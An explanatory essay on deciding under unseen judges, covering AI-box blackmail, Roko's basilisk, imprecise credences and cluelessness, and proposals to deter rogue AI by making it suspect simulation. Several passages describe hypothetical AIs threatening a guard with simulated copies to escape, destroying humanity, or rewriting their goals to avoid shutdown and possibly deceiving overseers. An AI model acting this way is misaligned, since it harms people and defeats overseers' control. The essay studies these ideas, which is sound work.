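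The AI's ability to copy the guard also gives him a defence. If a copy is accurate enough to count as him, the AI can check whether the copy gives in before threatening the original. If the copy refuses, the AI learns that the original would too, and making a million more would use up computing power without getting it out of the box. A guard who would refuse is therefore less likely to receive a serious threat. The guard can also question whether a machine in a box could run a million human minds, and he may be able to switch it off, while an agent facing an unseen simulator can do neither.

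### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user called Roko posted a more elaborate version of this type of threat on the discussion site LessWrong. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, he suggested that a future superintelligence might have committed itself to punish people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would make a good superintelligence more likely to exist. The superintelligence would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they could best predict what it would do. The idea is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning about it was supposed to put people in danger.

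Roko was arguing against building an AI that reasoned in this way about humanity's idealised values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. This drew much more attention to the idea and led many outsiders to think the site's users accepted it, although most who commented had rejected it.

Roko's threat needs no message. LessWrong explains it with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Alice knows Bob's program, so she can see that he will reward her if she leaves him money and punish her if she doesn't. She can therefore respond to his threat before he exists. In Schelling's terms, her prediction of what Bob would do replaces the communication that a kidnapper would make by phone.

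Most objections concern Bob's motive. By the time he exists, Alice has either left the money or not, and punishing her would use up resources without changing that. He would do better to make her believe that he will punish her and then not do it. To rule out this trick, Alice would need very detailed knowledge of how he thinks. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. A person who vaguely imagines a vengeful AI isn't predicting any particular machine, so imagining it gives no machine an incentive to punish them.

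These are strong objections to the basilisk as a threat against people today. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* notes that LessWrong users generally agree that the basilisk doesn't work, but calls their reasons inconclusive. The many-gods objection applies here too, since a future AI could just as easily punish people who helped build it, for instance for rushing the work.

### Why refusing can prevent threats

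Yudkowsky's other answer was that the agent should accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail, even from a judge that could predict the agent accurately. Suppose a threatener gains 10 units if its victim gives in, loses 1 unit by setting up the threat and would lose 3 more by carrying it out. The victim loses 10 units if it gives in and 100 if the threatener punishes it.

| Victim's policy, known to the threatener | What threatening yields | What the threatener does | Victim's loss |
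|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | 10 − 1 = 9 | Threatens | 10 |
| Refuse | −4, or −1 if it drops the threat | Leaves the victim alone | 0 |

The victim that refuses does better because the threatener can see that a threat won't work. The victim doesn't have to refuse every time, only often enough that threatening it isn't worthwhile. If it is known to give in with probability g, a threatener that always carries out failed threats expects 10g − 1 − 3(1 − g) units, which is above zero only if g is greater than about 0.31.

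Schelling described the same advantage in ordinary bargaining. People may prevent a threat by seeming too obstinate to respond to it, or by being unreachable. Yudkowsky's advice not to think in detail about distant blackmailers is a way of being unreachable, because a victim who hasn't worked out the threat can't respond to it.

Decision theories disagree about whether the victim should refuse once the threat has arrived. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Refusing can't undo a threat that has already been made, so if punishment is certain, the victim should give in and lose 10 units instead of 100. A threatener that knows the victim reasons this way will make the threat. A causal decision theorist can avoid this by committing in advance to refuse, as long as the commitment can still affect what the threatener does. The commitment can't change a prediction the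 threatener has already made.

Two alternatives come from the LessWrong community. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every accurate copy or model of its own reasoning, including the threatener's model of it. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it knew what situation it was in. Both theories can recommend refusing even after the threat arrives, if refusing would have prevented the threat.

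Timeless and updateless decision theories can also help the threatener. A causal Bob has no reason to punish Alice for a choice she has already made, but a timeless or updateless Bob may have one, because his policy influenced her through her prediction of it. According to LessWrong, an agent that can carry out such threats need not be vulnerable to them. *Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki's article on the affair, quotes a stronger claim by Yudkowsky that, under his decision theories, rational agents should ignore blackmail. In 2010 he had called this an "obvious equilibrium" but acknowledged that nobody could prove it until there was a better version of his theory.

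### Where refusal fails

Refusal prevents a threat only if the threatener's choice depends on the victim's policy. Schelling warns that the victim's obstinacy has to be visible before the threatener commits. Otherwise the victim refuses, the threatener punishes them and both lose. When two parties act on predictions and never communicate, it may not be clear who committed first. A threatener could commit to punishing everyone who refuses, hoping that potential victims will predict this and give in. The theories that support refusal don't clearly explain why the victim's firmness should win over the threatener's.

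The threatener also has to recognise who will refuse. If it can't tell people apart, it will threaten everyone as long as more than 31 per cent of them give in, and a person who would never give in gains nothing from being firm. Human resolve is hard to predict, and many people who sincerely plan to refuse would weaken when facing the punishment. An AI might be a more predictable target or a more reliable refuser, since other agents could inspect its program.

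Testing, selecting and vengeful judges aren't bargaining, so refusal gives them no reason to stop. To find out whether refusal could help, the agent can ask whether the judge would still punish someone it knew it couldn't influence. The boxed AI would have no reason to punish such a guard, but a vengeful god would. The same question helps when it's unclear whether a judge is making a threat or an offer. A god that withholds heaven from unbelievers may be punishing them or only declining to reward them, depending on what it would have done if it couldn't influence anyone's behavior.

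Finally, a large enough punishment can make refusing worse than giving in, even if refusing nearly always prevents the threat. Suppose all the threateners an agent might face would threaten a victim that gives in, but only a share u of them would threaten and punish a victim that refuses. If giving in loses 10 units and being punished loses 100, refusing loses 100u units on average, so it is the better policy if u is below one in ten. If the punishment is a billion units, u has to be below one in 100 million. As in Pascal's mugging, the decision then depends on a tiny probability, and an agent that has never observed a judge has no way to estimate it.

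## Choosing an act when no probabilities can be justified

After these steps, an agent may still be unable to justify any probabilities. It can list possible judges and guess how each would treat it, but it has no grounds for calling one more likely than another. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and these can select different acts even when only three are available.

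Suppose the agent can live decently, live to entertain (as Hanson advised people in simulations to do) or stay inconspicuous. Either no judge exists or exactly one of three does. The payoffs are invented:

| | No judge | A judge that rewards decency | A judge that removes the dull | A judge that punishes attention-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live decently | 10 | 20 | −40 | 10 |
| Live to entertain | 6 | −20 | 60 | −50 |
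| Stay inconspicuous | 2 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

No act dominates another, so the agent needs some other rule.

### Equal weights, worst cases and regrets

Under equal weighting, the agent treats the four states as equally likely and picks the act with the highest average payoff. Under maximin, it picks the act whose worst payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, it works out how far each act would fall short of the best act in each state, and picks the act whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. For example, if it lives decently and the judge removes the dull, it gets −40 when it could have had 60, so its regret is 100.

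| Rule | Live decently | Live to entertain | Stay inconspicuous | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (average payoff) | 0 | −1 | −2 | Live decently |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −40 | −50 | −10 | Stay inconspicuous |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 100 | 60 | 70 | Live to entertain |

Equal weighting takes every payoff into account and favors no state over another. But the result depends on how the agent divides the possibilities into states, as it did with judges' criteria. Suppose a simulator might remove dull people either out of boredom or to save computing power, and the agent counts these as two states. The averages over five states are −8 for decency, 11.2 for entertaining and −3.6 for staying inconspicuous, so entertaining now ranks first.

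Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem, because listing the same payoffs twice changes neither the worst payoff nor the largest regret. Maximin also guarantees the agent a minimum, here −10, and requires only that the agent can rank the outcomes. But it ignores everything except each act's worst payoff. Even if living decently were worth a million units when no judge existed, the agent would stay inconspicuous to avoid a possible loss of 40. The agent could also change the answer by imagining another judge. If a fifth state contains a judge that punishes hiding with −60 and ignores everything else, the worst payoffs are −40, −50 and −60, and maximin favors living decently. The agent can always imagine a harsher judge, so its choice depends on when it stops adding judges.

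Minimax regret has the advantage of counting missed opportunities as well as losses. An agent that stays inconspicuous gives up 70 units if the judge wanted entertainment, and maximin doesn't count this. But under minimax regret, adding an act that nobody would choose can change which act the rule recommends. Suppose the agent could also become a hermit, with payoffs of −5, −10, −40 and 40. The largest regrets are then 100 for decency, 90 for entertaining, 70 for staying inconspicuous and 100 for becoming a hermit. The recommended act changes from entertaining to staying inconspicuous only because becoming a hermit is now an option.

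An agent that could justify credences would not need these rules. With credences of 0.90 for no judge and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for the three judges in order, the expected utilities are 9.0 for decency, 5.2 for entertaining and 1.5 for staying inconspicuous. The agent can move credence from "no judge" to the judge that removes the dull, and decency stays ahead until that judge's share reaches about 0.067. But decency leads because the sanctions are modest. If each judge moved the agent's payoff a hundred times as far from the no-judge figure, the expected utilities would be −90, −74 and −48 in the same order, and staying inconspicuous would be best.

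### Credences that cover a range

An agent who cannot justify an exact credence may still be able to justify a range. In *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva compares a coin known to be fair with one of unknown bias. A credence of exactly one half in heads fits the evidence about the fair coin, but the evidence about the other coin doesn't single out any exact number. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga presents the case for ranges before arguing against it. According to that case, even an agent with unlimited computers and brain upgrades would seem to go wrong by adopting a very precise credence on such evidence.

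The usual way to represent an imprecise credence is as a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence. Suppose the agent keeps 0.05 and 0.02 for two of the judges in the table, but can say only that its credence in the judge that removes the dull is somewhere from 0.01 to 0.10. The remainder goes to "no judge". Each act then has a range of expected utilities:

| Credence in the judge that removes the dull | Live decently | Live to entertain | Stay inconspicuous |
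|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 0.7 |

Neiva applies five rules for such cases to Pascal's wager. In one, a cautious agent compares the acts' lowest expected utilities (5.5, 4.1 and 0.7). In another, an optimistic agent compares their highest (10.0, 9.0 and 1.7). Both agents choose decency here.

The other three rules are more permissive. Under E-admissibility, an act is permissible if it is best according to at least one credence in the range. Under maximality, it is permissible unless some other single act beats it according to every credence. Under interval dominance, it is permissible unless its highest expected utility is below another act's lowest. In this example, all three rules permit living decently and living to entertain, and rule out only staying inconspicuous. If the agent excluded no credences, staying inconspicuous would also be permissible,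 since it is best for someone whose credence is one third in the judge that removes the dull and two thirds in the one that punishes attention-seekers.

An infinite reward can remove this freedom. Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, shows that Pascal's wager still succeeds if an agent's credence in God is a range that excludes 0. It fails if the range includes 0, because the reward then has no chance on one of the agent's credences. Hájek had used such ranges to argue that a sceptical agnostic can resist the wager. Rinard replies that no rational agent has a range including 0 for any claim that could be either true or false. Duncan, in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, likewise calls the sceptical agnostic's position a form of dogmatism.

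Their replies are reasonable for a single god, but they don't settle a choice between opposed judges, where the net-probability rule applies. Suppose the chance of punishment for doing an act and the chance for omitting it are each between 8 and 12 in a million, and the agent knows nothing that links the two. Neither range includes 0, but the difference could be anywhere from −4 to 4 in a million. With a sanction of a trillion units, the expected gain from doing the act is between −4 million and 4 million. A larger sanction would widen this range without making either option required.

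Elga's best-known objection is that permissive rules let an agent turn down a certain gain. Suppose its credence in a simulator ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. One bet pays 15 units if there is a simulator and loses 10 if there isn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Together they are certain to pay 5 units. But each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −7.5 to 12.5, so the rules let the agent refuse the first and then the second.

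An agent can avoid this loss by choosing a plan for both bets together, since accepting both is certain to be better than refusing both. But the agent must still follow the plan after refusing the first bet, and critics of imprecise credences deny that past choices should affect later ones in this way.

### Cluelessness about consequences

Even without judges, someone who wants to do the most good faces a similar problem, which philosophers call cluelessness. They have to consider all the consequences of an act, including those centuries away, and may have no idea what they are. James Lenman raised this problem in 2000, partly because almost anything we do can affect which people are born later. Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. If an agent has no more reason to expect a distant effect in one direction than in the other, they can treat the two possibilities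 as cancelling out. The difficult cases are those where the agent has different reasons on each side and can't weigh them against each other.

Judges that count claps belong with the harmless cases, because a judge that forbids clapping is as easy to imagine as one that demands it. The judges in the table are difficult because their possible motives are too different to cancel by symmetry. For example, a simulator might want decency because it has a conscience, or drama because it is bored.

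*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbers to a simplified version of an example by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, or the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who might get malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to a sick child. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. If the donor grants the wish, the chance of running out is 0.3. If the donor saves a life, the population may grow, and the chance is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

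Granting the wish therefore has an expected value of 6, while buying nets has an expected value between −60 and 15. Under maximality, the donor may do either, even though the nets do ten times as much good for the children concerned.

### Possibilities the agent has never thought of

Kollin's co-author Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is worse than this example suggests, because the example assumes a complete list of outcomes. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he proposes that an agent evaluating acts should also allow for outcomes it has never considered or can describe only vaguely. He argues that the resulting ranges are too wide to compare any two strategies.

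*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides the argument into three premises. First, to prefer an act for its total consequences, an agent must in some sense expect that an idealised version of itself, able to add up all those consequences, would give the act the higher expected value. Second, if the agent's understanding is too coarse, it has no basis for expecting this of either act. Third, our understanding is that coarse, partly because we know so little about superintelligence, space settlement and possible interactions with other universes. If the premises are true, impartial concern for everyone's welfare never justifies preferring one act to another.

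Omitting a single judge from the table can change which act is favored. If the agent has never thought of the judge that removes the dull, living decently is best in each of the other three states, so it dominates both alternatives and the agent needs no credences to choose it. Adding that judge makes maximin and minimax regret favor other acts, and there may be further judges that nobody has imagined.

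DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't assume unknown possibilities cancel just because they could favor either act, since not knowing which act they favor is different from knowing that they favor both equally. A discovery also changes what an agent should expect of the possibilities it hasn't found. For example, an agent that has just noticed one judge hostile to quiet decency has some reason to suspect that it has overlooked others.

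Another reply is that an agent's best guess is worth following if it is even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni objects that people's guesses may reflect which hypotheses interest them. This objection seems right about unseen judges. Entertaining simulators come to mind easily because people enjoy stories about them, which is not evidence of how common they are.

It is harder to say where the argument stops applying. People buy houses and choose careers without foreseeing all the consequences, and nobody concludes that they can't compare their options. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) argues that there is no clear line between problems where an agent may trust its best guess and problems where it must suspend judgment. For DiGiovanni, an agent must suspend judgment when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That test leaves some cases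 unclear, but the choice among unseen judges clearly meets it, because dividing one state into two changed the answer.

### Getting some guidance back

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument. It received 76 entries, and the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Two of the three judges were Clifton and DiGiovanni, so this is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, but the winning essays contain useful ideas.

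Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can rule out some acts even without exact credences. The agent described earlier gives the judge that removes the dull a credence between 0.01 and 0.10. If it could also live a compromise life worth 6 units whatever that credence is, neither decency nor entertaining would beat the compromise throughout the range, because decency falls to 5.5 at one end and entertaining to 4.1 at the other. But tossing a fair coin to choose between decency and entertaining is worth at least 7.06 at every point in the range, so the agent is justified in preferring the coin toss to the compromise.

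Thornley also suggests choosing an act that is uniquely best according to at least one credence in the range. Clifton considers this a very weak reason to choose an act, since the same act may be terrible according to another credence. For example, living to entertain meets the condition but results in −50 if the judge punishes attention-seekers.

Magnus Vinding proposed asking how strongly the agent should prefer one act to another, instead of whether it is better. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges by half the sum of their widths. In the example, the midpoints are 7.75 for decency and 6.55 for entertaining, and the score is about 0.26 in favor of decency. A score of 1 would mean that the ranges just touched. This seems more sensible than letting one extreme credence block a comparison, but Clifton doubts that the ranges have definite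 enough ends. His doubt is reasonable, because raising the top credence from 0.10 to 0.15 would reverse the preference.

Kollin and colleagues propose a different approach called bracketing, in which the donor sets aside whatever it can't assess and decides on the rest. In the version they favor, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom it can still compare the total effects. In the malaria example, this group is the two children. Adding future people would make the comparison impossible, so the donor leaves them out and buys the nets.

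Their paper also considers a simpler version, in which the donor sets aside each beneficiary for whom it can't tell which act is better. They reject this version because of cases like this one. One act gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Bob or Carl. The other gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to either Bob or Carl. The donor has no idea which man would benefit from either act, so it sets both men aside and picks the first act for Ann's sake, even though the second would certainly have produced a total of 20 units instead of 11. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a 2026 essay by a pseudonymous author, defends the simpler version on the grounds that reasons to help come from particular people, that only Ann has a definite complaint, and that the total is not any person's welfare.

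Both versions can also rank acts in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because the donor may set aside different people in each comparison. Kollin and colleagues answer that all three acts are permissible in such cases, and that donors can avoid a series of switches that leaves them worse off by choosing among whole plans rather than one act at a time.

Bracketing concerns choices made for others, but Kollin and colleagues allow the beneficiaries to be short episodes in a person's life. An agent worried about a god that judges the dead could therefore treat this life and the afterlife as separate beneficiaries. If the agent can't tell which act would make its afterlife better, it can decide on the basis of this life. The method works less well for a simulator that might intervene tomorrow, because the punishment and the ordinary benefits of the act would fall within the same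 period.

### A pessimistic agent that respects precedent

Another possible response is caution, which Cohen and Hutter (2020) make precise in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They describe an idealised AI that learns from rewards between 0 and 1 and has a credence in each of many possible models of its world. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined credence exceeds a chosen fraction β, then follows the policy with the best worst case across those models.

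Applying this rule to the table of judges, with the exact credences given earlier, shows what β does:

| β | States the agent considers | Worst payoffs (decency, entertaining, inconspicuous) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | No judge | 10, 6, 2 | Live decently |
| 0.94 | The same, plus the judge that rewards decency | 10, −20, 0 | Live decently |
| 0.97 | The same, plus the judge that removes the dull | −40, −20, −10 | Stay inconspicuous |
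| 0.99 | All four | −40, −50, −10 | Stay inconspicuous |

At high values of β, the agent behaves as it would under maximin, but it still ignores judges to which it assigns a small enough credence. The agent therefore needs at least rough credences, and someone has to choose β.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can act on its behalf. The agent is more likely to defer when it thinks the mentor might earn much more than its own worst-case estimate. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it defers approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. This holds for any event simple enough for its models to detect, even if the designers never thought of it.

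The proof relies on something much like an unseen judge. For any such event, the agent's models include a world identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can distinguish this world from the real one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking the zero-reward world seriously and so avoids the event. If it also takes seriously a world where failing to cause the event immediately ends all rewards, every option has a worst case of zero, and the agent defers to the mentor.

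This is a good model of why caution favors familiar conduct, but it depends on familiar conduct being safe. The mentor's way of life protects the agent only if no judge objects to it, and someone facing unseen judges has no mentor known to have satisfied them. Cohen and Hutter's agent would also need an infeasible amount of computation unless its models were very simple, and the results about its performance hold only in the long run. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments, published by Chris Gaskett in 2003, in which extreme worst-case reasoning did more harm than good.

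### Acting on ordinary reasons

People without a mentor still have ordinary reasons for acting, such as keeping a promise or helping someone in pain. DiGiovanni accepts that his argument does not undermine these reasons. Rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide an agent that is clueless about total consequences. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another competition essay, goes further and recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular acts instead of an estimate of everyone's welfare.

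Applied to unseen judges, the argument is that an agent with no idea what they want has no reason from them to choose one act over another, so only its ordinary reasons are left. In the formula for expected utility, these reasons make up v(a), the value of the act apart from any judge. The agent usually knows much more about v(a) than about the rest of the sum. If it acts on its ordinary reasons, it also doesn't have to change its whole life each time somebody imagines a new judge.

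The philosopher Brian Hedden's objection to principles like bracketing applies here. When two options cannot be compared, a small extra reason for one need not settle the choice, as it would if they were exactly equal. Suppose the expected gain from an act is between −4 million and 4 million units, as in the earlier example. If the act also has an ordinary benefit of 10 units, the range becomes −3,999,990 to 4,000,010, which still includes large gains and large losses.

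Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because it assumes that the agent must still weigh reasons it can't assess. Hedden's objection seems stronger when the ordinary reason and the sanction concern the same thing, such as the agent's own comfort. An agent that gives up a pleasant evening can hardly deny that eternal pain is relevant to its comfort. The objection is weaker when the ordinary reason is a duty. Someone who refuses to torture a prisoner because torture is wrong isn't estimating their own future welfare, so not knowing what a judge would do doesn't weaken their reason.

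Even then, ordinary conduct may not be safe. An agent that lives decently in the table loses 40 units if the judge removes the dull, and it hasn't shown that this judge is unlikely. It can say only that it had no better grounds for doing anything else, and even that may change with very little evidence. Suppose the agent learned enough to raise the lower bound on the net probability from −4 to 0.1 in a million, while the upper bound stayed at 4 in a million. A sanction of a trillion units would then be worth at least 100,000 units in expectation, and an agent that follows expected utility would have to put the judge's wishes ahead of most of what it ordinarily cares about.

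## Artificial agents that may be in a simulation

Some writers hope that AI systems will worry about unseen judges. An AI more powerful than everyone around it would have little to fear from people, but it might still treat them well if it suspected it was in a simulation and the simulators would reward or punish it. In an early version of this idea, the people who want to influence the AI would later run the simulation themselves, so they could announce in advance what they would reward.

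### Rolf Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

In 2007, Rolf Nelson asked what people could do that year to deter a hostile AI that might appear in 2040. In his example, a rogue AI's only goal is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into a computer to do this, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

Nelson's answer was a public promise. If a friendly AI arrives in 2040 instead of a rogue one, the person making the promise will later ask it to create the rogue AI that never existed, with the goals and observations it would have had. People will switch this copy off before it finishes its calculation if it tries to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it spares humanity. A real rogue AI would have read about the promise on the internet and could not tell whether it was the original or the copy.

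Nelson also published a more general version, the Open Promise, on the blog where he later posted *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). People would commit to asking a friendly AI which promise would have helped most, and then to keeping that promise as if they had made it. Keeping it should use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. Nelson's example of a worthwhile benefit is reducing the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 per cent to below 49.9995 per cent.

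A rogue AI could have reason to suspect that it is simulated even if only a random sample of possible rogue AIs is ever simulated. This answers the objection that nobody could simulate them all, since one might want digits of pi and another large prime numbers. Suppose that friendly and rogue futures are equally likely, that a rogue AI could have any of a thousand equally likely goals, and that a friendly civilisation picks ten of these goals at random and simulates one AI with each. On average, there are ten simulated AIs with any given goal for every real one. An AI that weighted the possibilities by these numbers would have a credence of 10/11, or about 0.91, that it was simulated. Under the self-sampling assumption, with only these simulated and real AIs in the reference class, its credence would be 0.5. Neither result depends on how many goals are possible.

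Both depend on somebody keeping the promise. If the chance that a friendly civilisation keeps it is only one in a thousand, the credence of 0.91 falls to about 0.01. Nelson lists several ways the plan could fail. People might not bother once they were safe, or might find a trivial way to meet the obligation. The simulated AI might escape, and a later society might consider it wrong to create such a mind at all. Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but was worth attempting, given what was at stake.

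He also noticed that in 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar threat against a human villain, Dr. Evil. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not give in. People generally don't change their behavior when they hear simulation arguments, and one possibility in the 2012 list is that other powerful minds might not either.

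### When complying is worthwhile

Nick Bostrom discussed the general idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture": an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation behaves as it expects the simulators to reward. Let q be the AI's credence that it is simulated, r its gain from complying if it is, and k its loss from complying if it isn't:

| | The AI is simulated | The AI is not simulated |
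|---|---|---|
| Comply | r | −k |
| Ignore the simulators | 0 | 0 |

Complying has an expected utility of qr − (1 − q)k, so the AI should comply if

qr > (1 − q)k

If q is 0.01 and r is 100, the left side is 1. The AI then complies when k is 0.5, which makes the right side 0.495, but not when k is 1,000,000, which makes the right side 990,000.

An AI with an easily satisfied goal is more like the first case. Nelson's rogue AI could finish its calculation without using the whole Earth, so if it isn't simulated, it loses only some time and a little security by sparing humanity. If it is simulated, it still gets what it wants, because it can complete the calculation inside the simulation. An AI that wants paperclips might not count simulated ones, in which case it would gain nothing by complying unless the simulators offered to make paperclips in their own world.

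Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, explains why insatiable goals are a problem. If an AI's utility grows in proportion to the number of paperclips, it might ignore the simulators even if it thinks it is fairly likely to be simulated, because it could make so many paperclips if it isn't. If its utility approaches an upper limit instead, the extra paperclips add very little, and more of its expected utility depends on what happens if it is simulated. Casper credits this point to Bostrom.

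The objection is sound when both the loss and the reward are fixed, but the simulators can offer an insatiable AI more. In the example where k is 1,000,000, the AI would comply if r were 100 million, since 0.01 × 100 million is slightly more than 990,000. The simulators could also ask for less. An AI that wanted every star in the universe would lose very little by leaving one to humanity. According to Nelson's list, even asking for less fails if any change to the AI's plans, however small, carries a significant minimum loss or risk. Sparing people might carry such a risk, because they could build a rival AI.

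Casper compares an AI's belief in simulators to an off-switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing. In his example, an AI designed to make people happy might do so by artificially stimulating their brains. If it expected human simulators to switch it off for this, it would have a reason to find a method that people approved of. He suggests encouraging the belief by telling an early general-purpose AI that developers had simulated its precursors before building them. If the AI thinks that many AIs like it run in simulations and few in the real world, it should conclude that it is probably simulated.

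Casper notes that the belief might weaken if the AI never sees its simulators intervene. With r at 100 and k at 0.5, the AI complies only while q is above about 0.005. If q starts at 0.01 and the AI thinks simulators would have a 10 per cent chance of intervening each year, q falls below that threshold after seven years without intervention. Nelson's version avoids this because his simulators do nothing until the AI makes its decisive choice.

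The condition also assumes that the AI knows what its simulators want. Suppose it thinks that simulators would reward sparing humanity with probability s and would punish it equally severely otherwise. The AI should then comply if

q(2s − 1)r > (1 − q)k

With q at 0.01, r at 100 and k at 0.5, s has to be above about 0.75. Nelson's promise makes the values of one group of simulators clear, but the AI may suspect that a different group is simulating it. If the people keeping the promise make up a tenth of the simulators it takes seriously, and the rest are as likely to punish it for sparing humanity as to reward it, s is only 0.55. The left side is then 0.1, and the AI ignores all the simulators. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* includes this kind of possibility, in which other simulation arguments completely outweigh the one Nelson wants the AI to consider.

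### Simulators who reward kindness to the weak

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post from April 2025, is aimed at AIs that are sure they have won. Such an AI might calculate that machines always defeat their makers, so no friendly civilisation exists to keep a promise like Nelson's. But according to the post, simulators could edit the AI's reasoning. They can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can stop simulated minds from noticing certain truths and make false mathematics appear to work. An AI that thinks it has proved nobody can challenge it may therefore have reached that conclusion only because the simulators wanted it to.

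The deception tests how a strong agent treats weak ones when it thinks it has absolute power. In one of the post's examples, a cabal of old women rules a world where magic works, and mathematics seems to prove that it should. If the women are kind to the poor, the simulators later introduce themselves and give them resources in the real world, but if they are cruel, they get no reward. The simulators substitute actors for anyone the women decide to torture. They also don't punish the women harshly, because they may be taking a similar test. A strong agent that knows of such tests has a reason to be kind in case it is in one, as in Bostrom's argument about simulators who may themselves be simulated.

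The hope in the post is that an AI will spend about 0.0000001 per cent of the universe on people in case it is in such a test, even if it considers that unlikely. At the post's figure of 10²² stars within reach, that share would be ten trillion stars. An AI that wanted every star for itself would give up that share if it had at least one chance in a billion of being in a test whose reward was worth a whole universe.

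A chance this small raises the difficulties of Pascal's mugging and the many-gods objection again. If another simulator would take a universe's worth of resources from an AI that let itself be distracted from its goal, the AI has to compare the probabilities of the two simulators to within one part in a billion.

A commenter who had proposed his own trade between people and AIs raised this problem. Simulators might care about octopuses, or might be crystal people who hate to see anyone break rocks. He thinks the problem affects every such proposal to some extent, but is worse here because the AI can't trust its own logic. "Agent" may seem a natural category to us, but an AI that doubts everything can't be sure its simulators recognise the category.

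The post's author replied that the AI could be kind to all weaker agents, because it could give a billionth of the universe to each of hundreds of millions of groups and still keep most of it. The author also thought that few of them would want humans to suffer, because evolution tends to produce similar minds. This is a good reply if the possible simulators want different but compatible things. The commenter answered that the universe no longer has enough room once the AI counts rocks as agents, or counts beings that don't yet exist. He added that simulators from a world with different logic need not have evolved at all, so he couldn't say how many of them would enjoy torture.

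His own suggestion was that the winners in different branches of reality could make deals with one another first and include less familiar partners later. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, people may have won in some branches since the release of ChatGPT and AIs in others. This order is better because an AI that developed among people would know a lot about what human winners in other branches wanted, but much less about anyone else who might be simulating it.

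*Message to Any Future AI* is addressed to the machines it is meant to influence. It argues that the AI reading it is probably in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, built to test whether it is benevolent to humans. Part of the argument uses Nelson's idea. An AI that accepted this conclusion would also know what the judge wanted. But the text is only weak evidence of what the judge wants, because anyone who wanted to protect humanity would have a reason to write it whether or not it was true.

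### An AI that changes its own goals

A powerful judge might give an AI a reason to change its goals as well as its behavior. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe how this could happen among agents that can meet. (An AGI is an AI with general intelligence; the orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.) They imagine a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to care about them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes, because this should result in more paperclips than being switched off would.

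Adopting a new goal is worthwhile for an AI only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its goals. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI far stronger than everyone around it would keep its goals, while one with a few powerful neighbors would make some changes. If many equally advanced AIs were competing for survival, each might give up almost all of its original goals.

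The conditions concern other agents in the AI's own world, but they can also be applied to simulators. An AI that seems to be the strongest agent in its world can't be sure that it is, because someone outside might be running that world. Simulators could also read the AI's program, so it would be harder for the AI to deceive them by pretending to change its goals or by hiding a mechanism to restore the old ones.

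The AI would still have to know which goals would please its judges. Wrongly changing its goals is riskier than choosing a single wrong act, because once its goals have changed it will no longer want to change them back. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser agrees to care about thumbtacks too, and then, judging by its new goals, agrees to start hating paperclips. They suggest that it should allow further changes only if these also serve its original goal.

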